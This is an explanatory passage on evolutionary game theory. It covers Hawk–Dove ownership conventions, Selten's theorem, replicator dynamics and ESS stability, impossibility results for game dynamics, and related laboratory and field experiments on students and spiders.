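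Animals that ignore roles and play Hawk half the time fight in a quarter of their contests. Under either role rule they never fight, and the average payoff doubles from 0.5 to 1. Geritz (2011), in *Evolution and the Theory of Games*, remarks that escalated fights are much less common in reality than the basic Hawk–Dove model predicts. Geritz also considers the case where finding out its role lowers an animal's payoff. With these payoffs, a role rule still resists strategies that ignore roles as long as the reduction is less than 0.5.

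Ownership coordinates the players' actions here, as the coin toss does in Chicken. In a correlated equilibrium, each player gets a suggested action from an outside signal, and nobody gains by ignoring the suggestion. According to *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's*, if roles don't affect payoffs, the patterns of play that an ESS can produce are exactly the strict and symmetric correlated equilibria of the game without roles.

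### Why owners usually win

The model gives no reason to prefer Bourgeois to the reverse rule, and any other visible difference between the players could settle the contest as well as ownership does. Yet owners usually win, and Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, list cases from sea urchins to mammals. The reverse rule is rare. Geritz repeats Maynard Smith's example of it, the social spider *Oecobius civitas*, which lives in groups where each spider has its own web and hiding hole. A spider driven out of its hole runs into another web, whose owner leaves and enters a third, so one intrusion can displace a series of spiders.

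One likely reason is that territories are often worth more to their owners, who may have explored them, built a nest there and settled boundaries with the neighbours. Suppose the prize is worth 2.4 to the owner and 1.6 to the intruder, and that everyone ignores roles and plays Hawk half the time. Hawk then earns 0.2 more than Dove for an owner and 0.2 less for an intruder, so Bourgeois mutants have an advantage from the start and mutants with the reverse rule have a disadvantage. Maynard Smith and Parker, who called these rules the "common-sense" and "paradoxical" strategies, showed that a population that ignores roles also evolves towards the common-sense one in contests of persistence. In the Hawk–Dove example, a population that already follows the paradoxical rule can still keep it, because an owner who resists a Hawk intruder would earn −0.8 on average instead of 0.

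A difference in strength can make the paradoxical rule unstable. If owners win a share p of their fights, an owner who fights a Hawk intruder gets 2p − 4(1 − p) on average. When p is above two thirds, this is more than the 0 it gets by retreating, so the rule fails. Owners may well be stronger on average, because strong animals win territories and keep them.

Alan Grafen pointed out in 1987 that intruders that can't breed without a territory have little to lose by fighting for one. But Kokko and colleagues note that owners face the same stakes, since an owner that loses its territory is then in the intruder's position.

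They also objected to treating the value of a territory and the cost of a fight as fixed. If intruders keep taking over territories, a territory is worth less, because its new owner will soon lose it too. If many animals die in fights, those that wait for a vacancy have fewer rivals. Their model has owners, who breed, and "floaters", who have no territory and visit occupied ones. For example, let owners and floaters both die at a rate of 0.2 from causes other than fighting, and let a fight kill the loser one time in five. Per unit of time, each owner has one offspring and each floater visits one territory. The model then gives four floaters per territory if nobody fights, and two if every visit leads to a fight.

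This feedback doesn't remove the paradoxical rule, which is stable whenever full respect for ownership is and can be stable when full respect is not. The rule does best when owners die soon and floaters live long and find many territories, since losing a territory then matters less. The feedback does change where evolution tends to lead. Kokko and colleagues assumed that in the ancestral population everyone fought over every territory. From there, even if owners are no stronger than floaters, evolution in their model most often leads to full respect for ownership or to partial respect, in which owners always defend and floaters sometimes challenge them. Differences in strength reinforce this tendency.

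Experiments on real animals have not yet shown how much of owners' success is pure convention. Kokko and colleagues reviewed these experiments and found them inconclusive, because many could not separate an animal's willingness to fight from its ability to win.

### Selten's theorem

The loss of the half-Hawk ESS in Hawk–Dove is an example of a general result. Selten showed in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (1978; journal article 1980) that if opponents always have different roles and each knows its own role, a strategy is evolutionarily stable only if it is a strict Nash equilibrium.

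Geritz's lecture notes give a short proof that an ESS in such a contest must be a strict equilibrium. Consider a mutant that differs from the residents only in what it does as an intruder. When two such mutants meet, one is the owner and behaves exactly as a resident owner would, so the mutant's new behaviour never meets itself. Let d be the amount an intruder loses by behaving like the mutant. Since each animal is an intruder half the time, a resident earns d/2 more than a mutant, whether the opponent is a resident or a mutant. If d is zero, the mutant ties with the residents against both opponents, and the stability condition fails because it requires residents to do better against mutants. The same argument applies to changes in the owner's behaviour. An ESS must therefore have a positive d for every possible change in either role, which makes it a strict equilibrium.

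When contestants have no roles, residents that play Hawk half the time resist mutants that fight more often, because two such mutants hurt each other. With roles, this protection can fail. Suppose a mutant plays Hawk half the time as an owner and always as an intruder. Against residents it earns 0.5, as they do against each other. Against another mutant it earns 0.5 as an intruder and −0.5 as an owner, an average of 0, and a resident also averages 0 against a mutant. The mutant is therefore neutral, and its share of the population can drift.

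Because a mixed equilibrium is never strict, an ESS of a contest with roles never randomises. This makes it much easier to find than an ESS of a game without roles. One only has to check, for each pairing of an owner's action with an intruder's action, whether either player could do as well by switching.

The theorem may not hold if two intruders sometimes meet on an empty territory, because a mutant intruder can then face another mutant intruder. An ESS may involve randomising when two intruders meet. Maynard Smith and Parker also found that serious fights return when animals are not fully informed about the difference between them.

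Before Selten's theorem, Maynard Smith and Parker analysed contests of persistence over a prize worth v. They counted it as an ESS for the owner to hold out to some cost M greater than v and for the intruder to give up at once. But the owner never has to hold out against such an intruder, so an owner prepared to bear a cost of 2v does exactly as well as one prepared to bear 1.5v. The equilibrium is therefore not strict, and by Selten's theorem the rule is only neutrally stable.

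In *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, Parker and Rubenstein use "reserve strategy" to mean what an animal would do if it had to fight. They point out that either role rule is stable only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, but animals that follow the rule don't normally show it. Owners who would give up at a cost of 0.5v can therefore spread by drift. Once they are common, an intruder that persists gets a prize worth v at a cost of only 0.5v. This is an indirect invasion like those in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

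Some ties are harmless, like the one between Doves of two colours. *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends strictness to cover them by applying it to a set of equilibria as a whole. In contests with roles, these strict sets correspond to the evolutionarily stable sets described earlier.

### Two separate populations

Some roles are permanent. For example, a buyer may never be a seller, and flowers and the bees that visit them are different species. Each role then has its own population, and individuals meet only members of the other one. A mutant therefore never meets its own kind, so as long as the other population stays the same, selection cannot remove a mutant that does as well as the residents.

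Cressman and Apaloo define stability for a pair of populations with a condition like local superiority. After any small change in the two mixes, the original strategy of at least one population must earn more than that population's current average. If members of each population meet only members of the other, a pair of strategies satisfies this condition exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Under the replicator equation, the strict equilibria are also the only states to which both populations return after every small disturbance. Within a single population, by contrast, some states that are not ESSs are also restored after every small disturbance.

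Hawk–Dove shows why the mixed equilibrium is unstable when players have different roles. In a single population, extra Hawks meet each other and soon become rarer again. If two populations play only against each other and the share of Hawks rises in one, the extra Hawks don't meet one another. Dove then has the higher payoff in the other population, and as Doves spread there, Hawk has the higher payoff in the first. The two populations diverge until one consists of Hawks and the other of Doves.

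In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the sides match, and the second wins 1 from the first if they don't. Whatever the two show, one of them would have done better with the other side, so there is no pure equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to show heads half the time, and since it isn't strict, the game has no evolutionarily stable strategy. If the first population shows heads slightly more than half the time, tails does better in the second. Once most of the second population shows tails, tails does better in the first too, and the shares of heads in both populations can cycle.

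Many conflicts between players with different roles have only a mixed equilibrium, such as those between a predator that searches one of two places and prey that hides in one of them. Nobody gains by deviating from this equilibrium, so Nash's condition holds, but no mutant does worse than the residents either. Roles can also remove an ESS from a game. If ties in rock-paper-scissors lower both players' payoffs, the equal mix is an ESS in a single population without roles, but there is no ESS when the players come from two separate populations or know their roles. Cressman and Apaloo note that mixed strategies can be stable again if the members of each population also compete among themselves.

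A game between two populations can have many stable states. Jost and Li (2018), in *Learning, evolution and population dynamics*, study a game in which a buyer offers a price from 0 to 50 and a seller independently asks for one. If the offer is at least as high as the asking price, the buyer earns 50 minus the offer and the seller earns the asking price. Otherwise both get nothing. If everybody names the same price, from 1 to 49, anyone who switches to another price earns less, so each of these prices gives a strict and therefore stable equilibrium. Mixed equilibria are not stable.

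The price that prevails depends on the populations' history. Sellers as a group would benefit from insisting on 50, but while buyers are still offering less, a seller who asks for less makes more deals and leaves more successors. In Jost and Li's simulations, populations with simpler ways of learning typically did better, because they tended to settle sooner on a price that suited them, which the other population then had to accept.

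### One population or two in the laboratory

*Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) tested the prediction that the same game leads to a mix of strategies in one population and to opposite strategies in two populations. Here, two Hawks earn nothing, a Hawk that meets a Dove earns 15 and the Dove earns 3, and two Doves earn 9 each. The mixed equilibrium is two thirds Hawk. Eight groups of students, seven of 12 and one of 10, each played 20 two-minute periods. The computer chose everyone's first action at random. After that, players could switch at any time and saw their earnings change at once.

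For ten consecutive periods, each player earned the average payoff against all the others in the group. For the other ten, the computer split the group in half, and players earned the average payoff against the other half only. Half of the groups started with the first arrangement and half with the second. The students knew that both arrangements existed, but not which one was in use, and the screen looked the same in both. They had no obvious way to agree on who should yield.

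With one population, the share of Hawks reached about two thirds within seconds and stayed there. With two populations, it jumped to two thirds or more and then fell about halfway towards the predicted 50%. By the end of a period, the share of Hawks was about 60 percentage points higher in one population than in the other. In the one-population periods, the same two groups differed by 23 points, close to the 21 that chance would produce.

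| | One population | Two populations |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings at the end, as a share of the maximum | 55% | 77% |
| Predicted share | 56% | 100% |

The separation was incomplete. On average, one player in the Hawkish half and one or two in the Dovish half still played the other strategy when the period ended. Oprea and colleagues had deliberately made separation difficult by choosing payoffs that give 3 to the half that gives way and 15 to the other. They suspect that the early jump in Hawk play was a kind of vendetta, which faded as it kept hurting both sides. Players in the Hawkish half also had more to gain from choosing the better strategy than those in the Dovish half, which may explain why more of them did so.

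The random starts made it possible to test what determines which half becomes the Hawks. In theory, if one half starts above two thirds Hawk and the other below, the first should become the Hawks. When such a start favoured the half that had been Hawkish in the previous period, that half was Hawkish again about 90% of the time. When it favoured the other half, either half was about equally likely to become the Hawks. Starts that favoured neither half had no detectable effect, and the earlier pattern usually returned.

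An earlier experiment by Friedman found much weaker support. Players chose simultaneously for only 10 to 16 rounds, and two populations came within one player of a pure equilibrium in just 14% of cases. The difference suggests that populations need time and frequent adjustment to reach the predicted states. Both experiments concern people who learn, so they test whether learning from payoffs leads to those states, not whether natural selection does.

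In a later paper, *Beyond Hawks and Doves*, Blázquez de Paz, Bigoni and Le Coq change the contest by making one population stronger than the other from the outset. They find that this kind of inequality can make coordination easier.

### Spiders that fight more than they should

In 1988, Peter Hammerstein and Susan Riechert tested an ESS with roles on wild desert spiders of the species *Agelenopsis aperta*, which fight over good web sites. In a New Mexico grassland, prey is scarce and the weather harsh. In a streamside woodland in Arizona, trees moderate the temperature, and prey and web sites are plentiful. Hammerstein and Riechert used field data on each population to build payoff tables, with payoffs measured in the number of eggs a spider could expect to lay in future. After comparing its weight with its opponent's, a spider could withdraw, display or escalate to a potentially harmful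 attack.

In the grassland, the predicted ESS was for the heavier spider to win unless the two were close in weight, in which case the owner would win. The spiders there behaved much as predicted. In the woodland, the predicted ESS was for an intruder of similar weight to withdraw, because other sites are easy to find and the contested one isn't worth a fight. Withdrawal was common there, but so were displays and threats that the ESS didn't include.

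Riechert (1993), in *Investigation of potential gene flow limitation of behavioral adaptation*, reports how often the owner escalated in contests between spiders of equal weight. In the woodland, where the model predicted no escalation, the owner escalated in 43% of 73 contests. The rate was higher in three drier habitats nearby (68% to 79%) and in the grassland (77% of 23 contests).

Hammerstein and Riechert suspected that spiders from the drier habitats kept bringing genes for aggression into the woodland population. At an ESS, selection eliminates a small group of mutants that arrives once, but it may not keep up with newcomers that arrive every year. Riechert first ruled out several other explanations. The woodland's streams had existed for hundreds of years, long enough for the spiders to adapt, and an isolated population in similar conditions behaved as predicted.

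Riechert then measured movement with low metal fences that guided wandering spiders into traps. Over five weeks, 8 of the 19 spiders trapped from the neighbouring dry woodland were crossing towards the stream, while only 1 of the 30 from the streamside was heading away from it. Genetic comparisons also indicated substantial mixing between the streamside population and its nearest neighbours.

Riechert put 76 young streamside spiders from the same ten egg cases into each of eight enclosures that kept other spiders out. Nets protected four of the enclosures from birds, which prey heavily on spiders by the stream. After six months, the open enclosures held an average of 10.8 spiders and the protected ones 19.0. The survivors in the open enclosures took longer to resume foraging after a puff of air that imitated an approaching bird, and they lost 74% of 20 contests against protected spiders of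 equal weight. In the next generation, which Riechert raised in the laboratory, descendants of the protected spiders won 12 of 14 contests.

Riechert concluded that genes from immigrants prevent the streamside spiders from adapting fully, since a single generation of predation without immigration was enough to make them more fearful. The experiment supports this only indirectly. It shows that the population contained both bold and fearful spiders and that birds quickly remove the bold ones, but every enclosure shut out immigrants, so it didn't compare selection with and without them. Only one of the four open enclosures produced any young, which also weakens the result for the next generation.

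## Whether a disturbed population returns

The ESS conditions compare the payoffs of residents and mutants while the mutants are still rare. How the shares of all the strategies then change over time determines whether the population returns to its old mix, moves to a new one, or keeps changing.

### The replicator equation

The standard model of this change is the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Suppose that offspring inherit their parent's strategy, and that the number of individuals with a given strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff. The population as a whole then grows at a rate equal to its average payoff. A strategy's share is its number divided by the total, so the growth rate of the share is the difference between these two rates:

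growth rate of a strategy's share = its payoff − the population's average payoff

In Hawk–Dove, with the payoffs used earlier, a Hawk earns 2 − 3p and a Dove 1 − p when a share p of the population plays Hawk. The equation gives p a rate of change of p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), so p rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above. If payoffs are growth rates per generation, Hawks take about 3.8 generations to spread from 10% to 40% of the population, and 4.6 more to reach 49%. The approach slows because the payoff difference shrinks near the equilibrium.

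Imitation can produce the same equation. Suppose people occasionally compare their payoff with that of a randomly chosen member of the population and, if the other person's strategy earns more, copy it with a probability proportional to the difference. The net flow from Dove to Hawk is then proportional to the chance that the two types meet, p(1 − p), times the payoff difference, as before. Cressman and Apaloo credit this rule to a 1997 article by Karl Schlag.

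### Rest points and Nash equilibria

At a rest point, the strategies' shares of the population don't change. This only requires that all the strategies in use earn the same, so every population with a single strategy is at rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperators earning 2 each stays as it is while there are no defectors, even though a defector would earn 3. All-cooperate is therefore a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium. Once a few defectors appear, they always earn 1 more than cooperators, and their share e grows at a rate of e(1 − e) per generation. Starting from one in a thousand, they make up half of the population after about 7 generations and 99.9% after about 14.

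A rest point is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close. It is asymptotically stable, or an attractor, if such a population also returns to it. Three results, which game theorists call the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory, connect these ideas to Nash equilibrium:

1. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
2. If a population that starts with every strategy present settles at some mix, that mix is a Nash equilibrium.
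3. Every strict Nash equilibrium is an attractor.

To prove that every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, suppose that a rest point is not one. Some unused strategy then earns more than the average there, by an amount d. Payoffs change continuously with the mix, so this strategy earns at least d/2 more than the average in every population close enough to the rest point. A few mutants who play it multiply exponentially until the population is no longer close, so the rest point isn't stable.

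A similar proof shows that a population with every strategy present can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. At any other point, some strategy earns more than the average by an amount d. If the population settled there, that strategy's share would eventually grow at a rate of at least d/2 forever and pass 100%, which is impossible. At a strict equilibrium, the resident strategy still earns more than every other strategy after a small change in the mix, so its share rises back towards 100%.

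Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that the converse of each of these statements is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's game, for example, all-S2 is a Nash equilibrium, but any group of S1 players can invade it, so it isn't stable and no population with both strategies settles there. The half-and-half mix in Hawk–Dove is an attractor but not a strict equilibrium.

Some populations never settle, so the result on populations that settle does not apply to them. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the replicator equation sends every uneven mix of the three actions round a closed loop. Rock gives way to paper, paper to scissors and scissors to rock, until the population is back where it began. Each action's share therefore has an average growth rate of zero over the loop, so all three actions must have earned the same on average. This is possible only if the average mix over the loop is one third of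 each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, though the population is never in equilibrium.

If a loss lowers a player's payoff more than a win raises it, the loops widen. The population spends longer and longer periods playing almost only rock, then almost only paper, then almost only scissors. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that in this case even the average mix of strategies over time may not settle.

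### Why an ESS attracts

Taylor and Jonker proved that an ESS attracts nearby populations if no unused action earns as much as the actions in use. Hofbauer, Schuster and Sigmund (1979) gave a one-page proof without this condition in *A Note on Evolutionary Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Christopher Zeeman had already found his own proof but had not published it.

Their proof follows a single quantity through time. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of the actions in the ESS, and x₁, x₂ and so on their current shares in the population. Define

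V = x₁^s₁ · x₂^s₂ · … · xₙ^sₙ

For the half-Hawk strategy, V is the square root of p(1 − p). It equals 0.3 when 10% of the population are Hawks and 0.5 when half are. In general, V has a single peak, where the population's mix equals the ESS.

The growth rate of a product of powers is the sum of the factors' growth rates, each multiplied by its exponent. Under the replicator equation, each share xᵢ grows at a rate equal to the payoff of action i minus the average payoff, u(x, x). Weighting these rates by the ESS shares gives

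growth rate of V = u(s, x) − u(x, x)

V grows at a rate equal to the amount by which someone who plays s would do better than the population's average. Because an ESS is locally superior, this amount is positive for every other mix close to s, so V keeps rising while the population is near s but not at it. The population can't circle forever, because V would have to fall at some point in each circle. It therefore approaches s, where V is highest. In Hawk–Dove, V grows at a rate of 2(1/2 − p)², which is also the residents' advantage over a mutant that plays Hawk with probability p.

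An ESS that uses every action does better than the population average against every other mix, so V rises everywhere. The population therefore returns after any disturbance that leaves all the actions present. An ESS that leaves some actions out may attract only nearby populations, as all-Stag does in the stag hunt.

### Attractors that are not ESSs

In games with two actions, a population returns to a mix after a small disturbance if and only if the mix is an ESS. Hofbauer and Sigmund add that the same is true of games in which the two players' payoffs are always equal. In other games with three or more actions, a population can return to a mix that is not an ESS, as in this example.

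| Row player's payoff | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | −4 |
| B | −3 | 0 | 5 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 0 |

All three actions earn 2/3 against a population that plays each a third of the time, so the even mix is a Nash equilibrium. A mutant that shifts all the weight from C to A, playing A two thirds of the time and B one third, also earns 2/3 against residents. Against another such mutant, it earns 2/3 while a resident earns only 1/9. The mutant can therefore invade at any share, and the even mix is not an ESS. Mutants that shift a smaller weight d from C to A earn 5d² more against each other than residents earn against them.

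The even mix is an attractor if each individual always plays the same action. After a small disturbance, the population spirals back to the even mix. One turn of the spiral takes about 13 generations and shrinks the deviation to about 1% of its original size.

The mutants' success doesn't last because only some of them do well. Suppose the population has shifted towards the mutant mix, to 40% A, 33.3% B and 26.7% C. A players now earn 0.93, B players 0.13 and C players 0.60. A group with two A players for every B player earns 0.67 on average, while a group with equal numbers of all three earns 0.56. But the first group's advantage comes entirely from its A players, and its B players earn the least of all. B therefore becomes rarer, which soon hurts the A players, because they earn 6 from each B player they meet. A's share then falls too, and the population swings round the even mix instead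 of leaving it.

Taylor and Jonker gave this explanation for a similar game. They argued that the mutant group could keep its advantage only if its more successful members passed some of their reproductive success to the others, so that the group's proportions stayed the same. When every mutant randomises between A and B, the proportions stay the same automatically because all offspring inherit the same two-to-one mixture. These mutants do take over a population that plays the even mix. Whether the population resists therefore depends on whether each individual plays a single action or a mixture, although the payoff calculation is the same in both cases.

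Even with single actions, only some populations converge to the even mix. All-A is a strict equilibrium of the same game because A earns 0 against itself, while B earns −3 and C earns −1 against it, so a large enough disturbance can move the population to all-A.

An equilibrium can be an attractor without being an ESS over a whole range of payoffs. In Taylor and Jonker's game, the payoffs in the three rows are (2, 1, 5), (5, α, 0) and (1, 4, 3). When α is between −8 and 8.5, the game has an equilibrium that uses all three actions. It is an attractor if α is below 3, but an ESS only if α is below 0. Taylor and Jonker also thought that the population would settle into a stable cycle for α slightly above 3, but according to Hofbauer and Sigmund, a later theorem shows that the replicator equation never has an isolated cycle with three actions. With four actions, it can have stable cycles, and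 simulations also show chaos.

These results matter to biologists who look for the ESSs of a game and treat them as its possible outcomes. Huttegger and Zollman (2010) criticise this practice in *The Limits of ESS Methodology*, using the Sir Philip Sidney game, which Maynard Smith devised in 1991. In this game, an animal that is either needy or healthy can send a signal that lowers its own chance of survival, and a relative then decides whether to give it a resource. Under certain conditions, the game has an ESS in which only needy animals signal and only those that signal get the resource. The signal must do enough harm that a healthy animal wouldn't gain by sending it, but little enough that a needy one would.

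This ESS became an important illustration of the idea that signals have to be costly to be reliable. Huttegger and Zollman argue that the game also has states that are not ESSs but are stable under the replicator equation, and that such states are probably widespread. Because the signaller and the relative have different roles, only strict equilibria can be attractors in this game. These other states are therefore stable only in the weaker sense that a disturbed population stays close to them.

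Taylor and Jonker still expected biologists to keep using the ESS. It is easier to calculate than an attractor, and it requires no assumption about how payoffs translate into growth.

### When generations don't overlap

The replicator equation describes continuous change. In a species whose adults all die before their offspring mature, the mix changes in jumps, from one generation to the next. If every individual has c offspring plus its payoff from the game, a strategy's share in the next generation is

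its present share × (c + its payoff)/(c + the average payoff)

With separate generations, an ESS does not always attract the population. Taylor and Jonker found examples in variants of rock-paper-scissors, and Cressman and Apaloo give one in which a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie −ε, with ε between 0 and 1. The even mix is an ESS that uses every action, so under the replicator equation the population spirals towards it from any starting point that includes all three actions. But the even mix repels the population for every such ε when generations are separate and c = 1. If ε is 0.1, a small deviation grows by about 14% per generation.

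The population can move away from the ESS because it changes in jumps, one per generation. Under the replicator equation, its path curves gently inwards as it circles the equilibrium. A jump instead follows a straight line in the path's initial direction, so it lands slightly outside the curve. A larger c weakens selection and shortens each jump. The ESS becomes an attractor once c exceeds (1 + ε²)/(2ε), which is about 5 when ε is 0.1. With c = 10, the deviation shrinks by about 0.2% per generation.

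*Evolutionary stability implies asymptotic stability under multiplicative weights* (Avramopoulos, 2016) proves that an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) attracts nearby populations if the size of the jumps follows a suitable rule, which may change the size from one step to the next. Badly chosen jumps can cause chaos. The result is useful in routing internet traffic, where a network regularly shifts data towards faster paths and overly large shifts can make the traffic oscillate.

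Sexual reproduction complicates inheritance, because offspring receive genes from two parents and may behave like neither. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003) report that in games with two or three actions, a population whose genes can produce the ESS returns to it after a small disturbance, although the proportions of the underlying genes may change. At that time, researchers had proved this for games with four or more actions only under further conditions.

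### Other ways of changing strategy

People can also choose a strategy that nobody around them uses. In the best-response model, a small fraction of the population reconsiders at each moment and switches to whichever strategy does best against the current mix. Starting from 10% Hawks, everyone who reconsiders chooses Hawk until the share reaches one half. If each person reconsiders once per unit of time on average, this takes about 0.6 units, whereas under the replicator equation the share approaches one half without reaching it. All-cooperate is not a rest point in the best-response model, because people can work out that defecting gives a higher payoff without seeing anyone do it.

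Other models require people to know less. In pairwise comparison, someone picks an action at random and switches to it if it does better than their current one. In a model based on the adjustment from Nash's existence proof, they switch if it does better than the population's average. Sandholm's *Local stability under evolutionary game dynamics* (2010) proves that an ESS attracts nearby populations under the best-response model and large classes of the other two, provided that no unused action ties with the actions in use. Ross Cressman had already proved the same for a wide range of imitation rules in 1997.

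In some games, the outcome is also the same across the whole range of starting mixes. Suppose that whenever players switch actions, the new ones lose value relative to the old, as when too many animals crowd into one place. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that the game then has a single equilibrium, which is an ESS, and that the population reaches it under the replicator equation, the best-response model and the model based on Nash's adjustment. If the new actions always gain value relative to the old instead, an equilibrium that uses all the actions repels the population under all three models.

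The models give different results for actions that are always a bad choice. An action is strictly dominated if some other strategy earns more whatever the opponents do. Under the replicator equation, such an action dies out if the population starts with all the actions present. For example, if rock-paper-scissors had an extra action identical to scissors except that it always earned 0.01 less, the ratio of that action to scissors would fall by 1% per generation, whatever the rest of the population did.

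Under pairwise comparison, the copy can survive. If a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, the population keeps cycling. Whenever paper is common, a paper player who happens to consider the copy sees that it earns far more than paper, and adopts it almost as readily as they would adopt scissors. People who already play the copy have little reason to change to scissors, because they would gain only 0.01. In each cycle, new players therefore replace those who have left.

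As Sandholm explains, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2007 that this is a general weakness. Every continuous model in which people do more than imitate allows strictly dominated strategies to survive in some games, provided it meets three mild conditions: actions with higher payoffs tend to spread, the population stops changing only at Nash equilibria, and people take up an unused action when it is the best reply. Imitation doesn't always eliminate dominated strategies either. According to Hofbauer and Sigmund, under many imitation rules an action can survive if it is dominated only by a mixture of actions, not by any single action.

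### No rule works in every game

Some processes lead to equilibrium in games where others don't, but no process in a very large class does so in every game. Hofbauer and Sigmund describe a proof of this, which Hofbauer published with Jeroen Swinkels. In this class, the population always moves towards a mix that does better against the present one, and its path depends continuously on the game's payoffs. For any such process, some games have a single, mixed equilibrium that the population fails to approach from a whole range of starting points.

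Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, reached a similar conclusion by limiting what the players know. They call an adjustment rule uncoupled if each player's changes depend on everyone's current play and the player's own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. The replicator equation for separate populations is uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no smooth, deterministic, uncoupled rule in continuous time leads to Nash equilibrium in every game, even when only games with a single equilibrium are considered.

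The proof needs only three players with two actions each. Suppose player 1 is indifferent between its actions only when player 2 mixes in a certain proportion. Player 2's indifference depends on player 3's mix in the same way, and player 3's on player 1's. The only equilibrium is for all three to mix in these proportions. When player 2 mixes in the right proportion, player 1 cannot tell whether the others are in equilibrium, because that depends on payoffs it doesn't know. A rule that leaves strategies unchanged at equilibrium must therefore leave player 1's mix unchanged whatever players 1 and 3 are doing.

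Near the equilibrium, then, player 1's movement depends only on how far player 2 has strayed, player 2's only on player 3, and player 3's only on player 1. If a, b and c measure the strength of these three reactions, small deviations grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy

λ³ = abc

Unless one of the reactions is zero, a borderline case that the theorem excludes, this equation has three solutions, spaced evenly around zero in the complex plane. At least one always has a positive real part, so some deviations grow and the equilibrium isn't stable.

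Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem leaves open whether players who know everyone's payoffs could do better. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (2023), Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues proved that for some games, even with this knowledge, no continuous deterministic rule, in discrete or continuous time, leads to the Nash equilibria from every starting point. Their definition of success also requires that arbitrarily small nudges can't keep the players moving among states that aren't equilibria.

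The equilibria of one such game form a closed ring, while the set of all possible mixes is a solid shape without holes. A continuous rule can't bring every mix to the ring, because that would require tearing the solid somewhere.

Such games depend on exact ties between payoffs, so a slight change in the payoffs can remove the obstacle. Milionis and colleagues therefore proved a second theorem about approximate equilibria, in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching. If the permitted gain is small enough, no rule leads only to the approximate equilibria in a certain set of games, and randomly drawn payoffs have a positive chance of producing a game in that set. They only conjecture a similar result for exact Nash equilibria in games without ties. That result would depend on how hard equilibria are to compute, because in a game with one known equilibrium, a rule could lead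 straight to it.

All these theorems concern rules that have to work in every game, but many kinds of game settle under a wide range of rules. Cressman and Apaloo describe animals that spread out over several feeding areas, each of which becomes less rewarding as more animals use it. If animals never move to a worse area, and some move to the best area whenever a better one exists, they always end up spread so that every occupied area is equally rewarding and no empty one is better. In an example with three areas, they reach the same split of about 51%, 35% and 14% whether they know the best area in advance or find out by visiting areas at random.

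### Games that mirror ecosystems

The replicator equation is closely related to the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to describe how species eat, compete with and help one another. An ecosystem with n species corresponds to a game with n + 1 strategies. The species coexist stably if and only if the corresponding mix of all the strategies is an attractor.

Çelik and colleagues use this link to find their class of games in which no ESS uses every action. They study ecosystems in which the signs of the interactions (who helps and who harms whom) rule out stable coexistence, however strong or weak the interactions are. The simplest case has two species that can't survive without each other. In the corresponding game, X and Y help each other, but each does badly against its own kind and against Z.

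| Row player's payoff | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Y | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three strategies earn 0 in the even mix, so it is a Nash equilibrium. If Z rises to 40% and the other two fall to 30% each, X and Y earn −0.1 and keep declining until only Z is left. If Z falls to 30%, X and Y earn 0.05 and spread until Z disappears. The even mix therefore separates populations that lose X and Y from those that lose Z, and only a population exactly at that mix stays there. Changing the payoffs without changing their signs moves this dividing point but can't make it an attractor.

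Çelik and colleagues prove that the same is true of any number of species that all need one another. Earlier researchers had found four such impossible ecosystems with three species, and a numerical search had suggested eleven more with four. The new proofs confirm all eleven. Çelik and colleagues also show that the obstacle is specific to pairwise interactions. Whatever the pairwise interactions are, adding suitable interactions among three or more species at a time can make coexistence stable. These interactions correspond to games with more than two players.

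### Cycles in the laboratory

In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock–Paper–Scissors Population Game* (2014), Timothy Cason, Daniel Friedman and Ed Hopkins tested whether people's behaviour cycles when the theory predicts it will. They used several versions of the game, two of which appear below.

| Row player's payoff, stable / unstable game | against rock | against paper | against scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
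| Rock | 36 / 60 | 24 / 0 | 66 / 66 |
| Paper | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 | 30 / 30 |
| Scissors | 24 / 0 | 96 / 72 | 36 / 60 |

Both games have the same single equilibrium, in which a quarter of the population plays rock, a quarter paper and half scissors, and everyone earns 48. Nash's condition therefore gives no reason to expect the two games to play out differently. In the stable game, each action does worse as more people choose it, and the equilibrium is an ESS that attracts every population under the standard models. In the unstable game, players earn 60 for a tie instead of 36, so those who crowd into one action do well against each other, and the equilibrium repels the population.

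In groups of eight, each person played against the whole group at once, and a coloured map on the screen showed which choices were currently most profitable. In one arrangement, people could change their choices continuously but only slowly. In another, they could change them instantly. In control sessions, everyone chose simultaneously in separate rounds.

Clear cycles appeared when people could change strategy only slowly, and their size, speed and direction agreed with the standard models of learning. The cycles were faster and more erratic when people could change instantly. They were weak or absent when play was divided into separate rounds, as in earlier experiments, which suggests that those experiments missed cycles because of how they organised play.

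The average mix of strategies over time came fairly close to the Nash equilibrium. Someone who looked only at these averages could conclude that the groups had settled, even where the mix kept cycling. The best-response model predicts a cycle whose average also captured some patterns that the equilibrium missed.

### Yeast that returns from both sides

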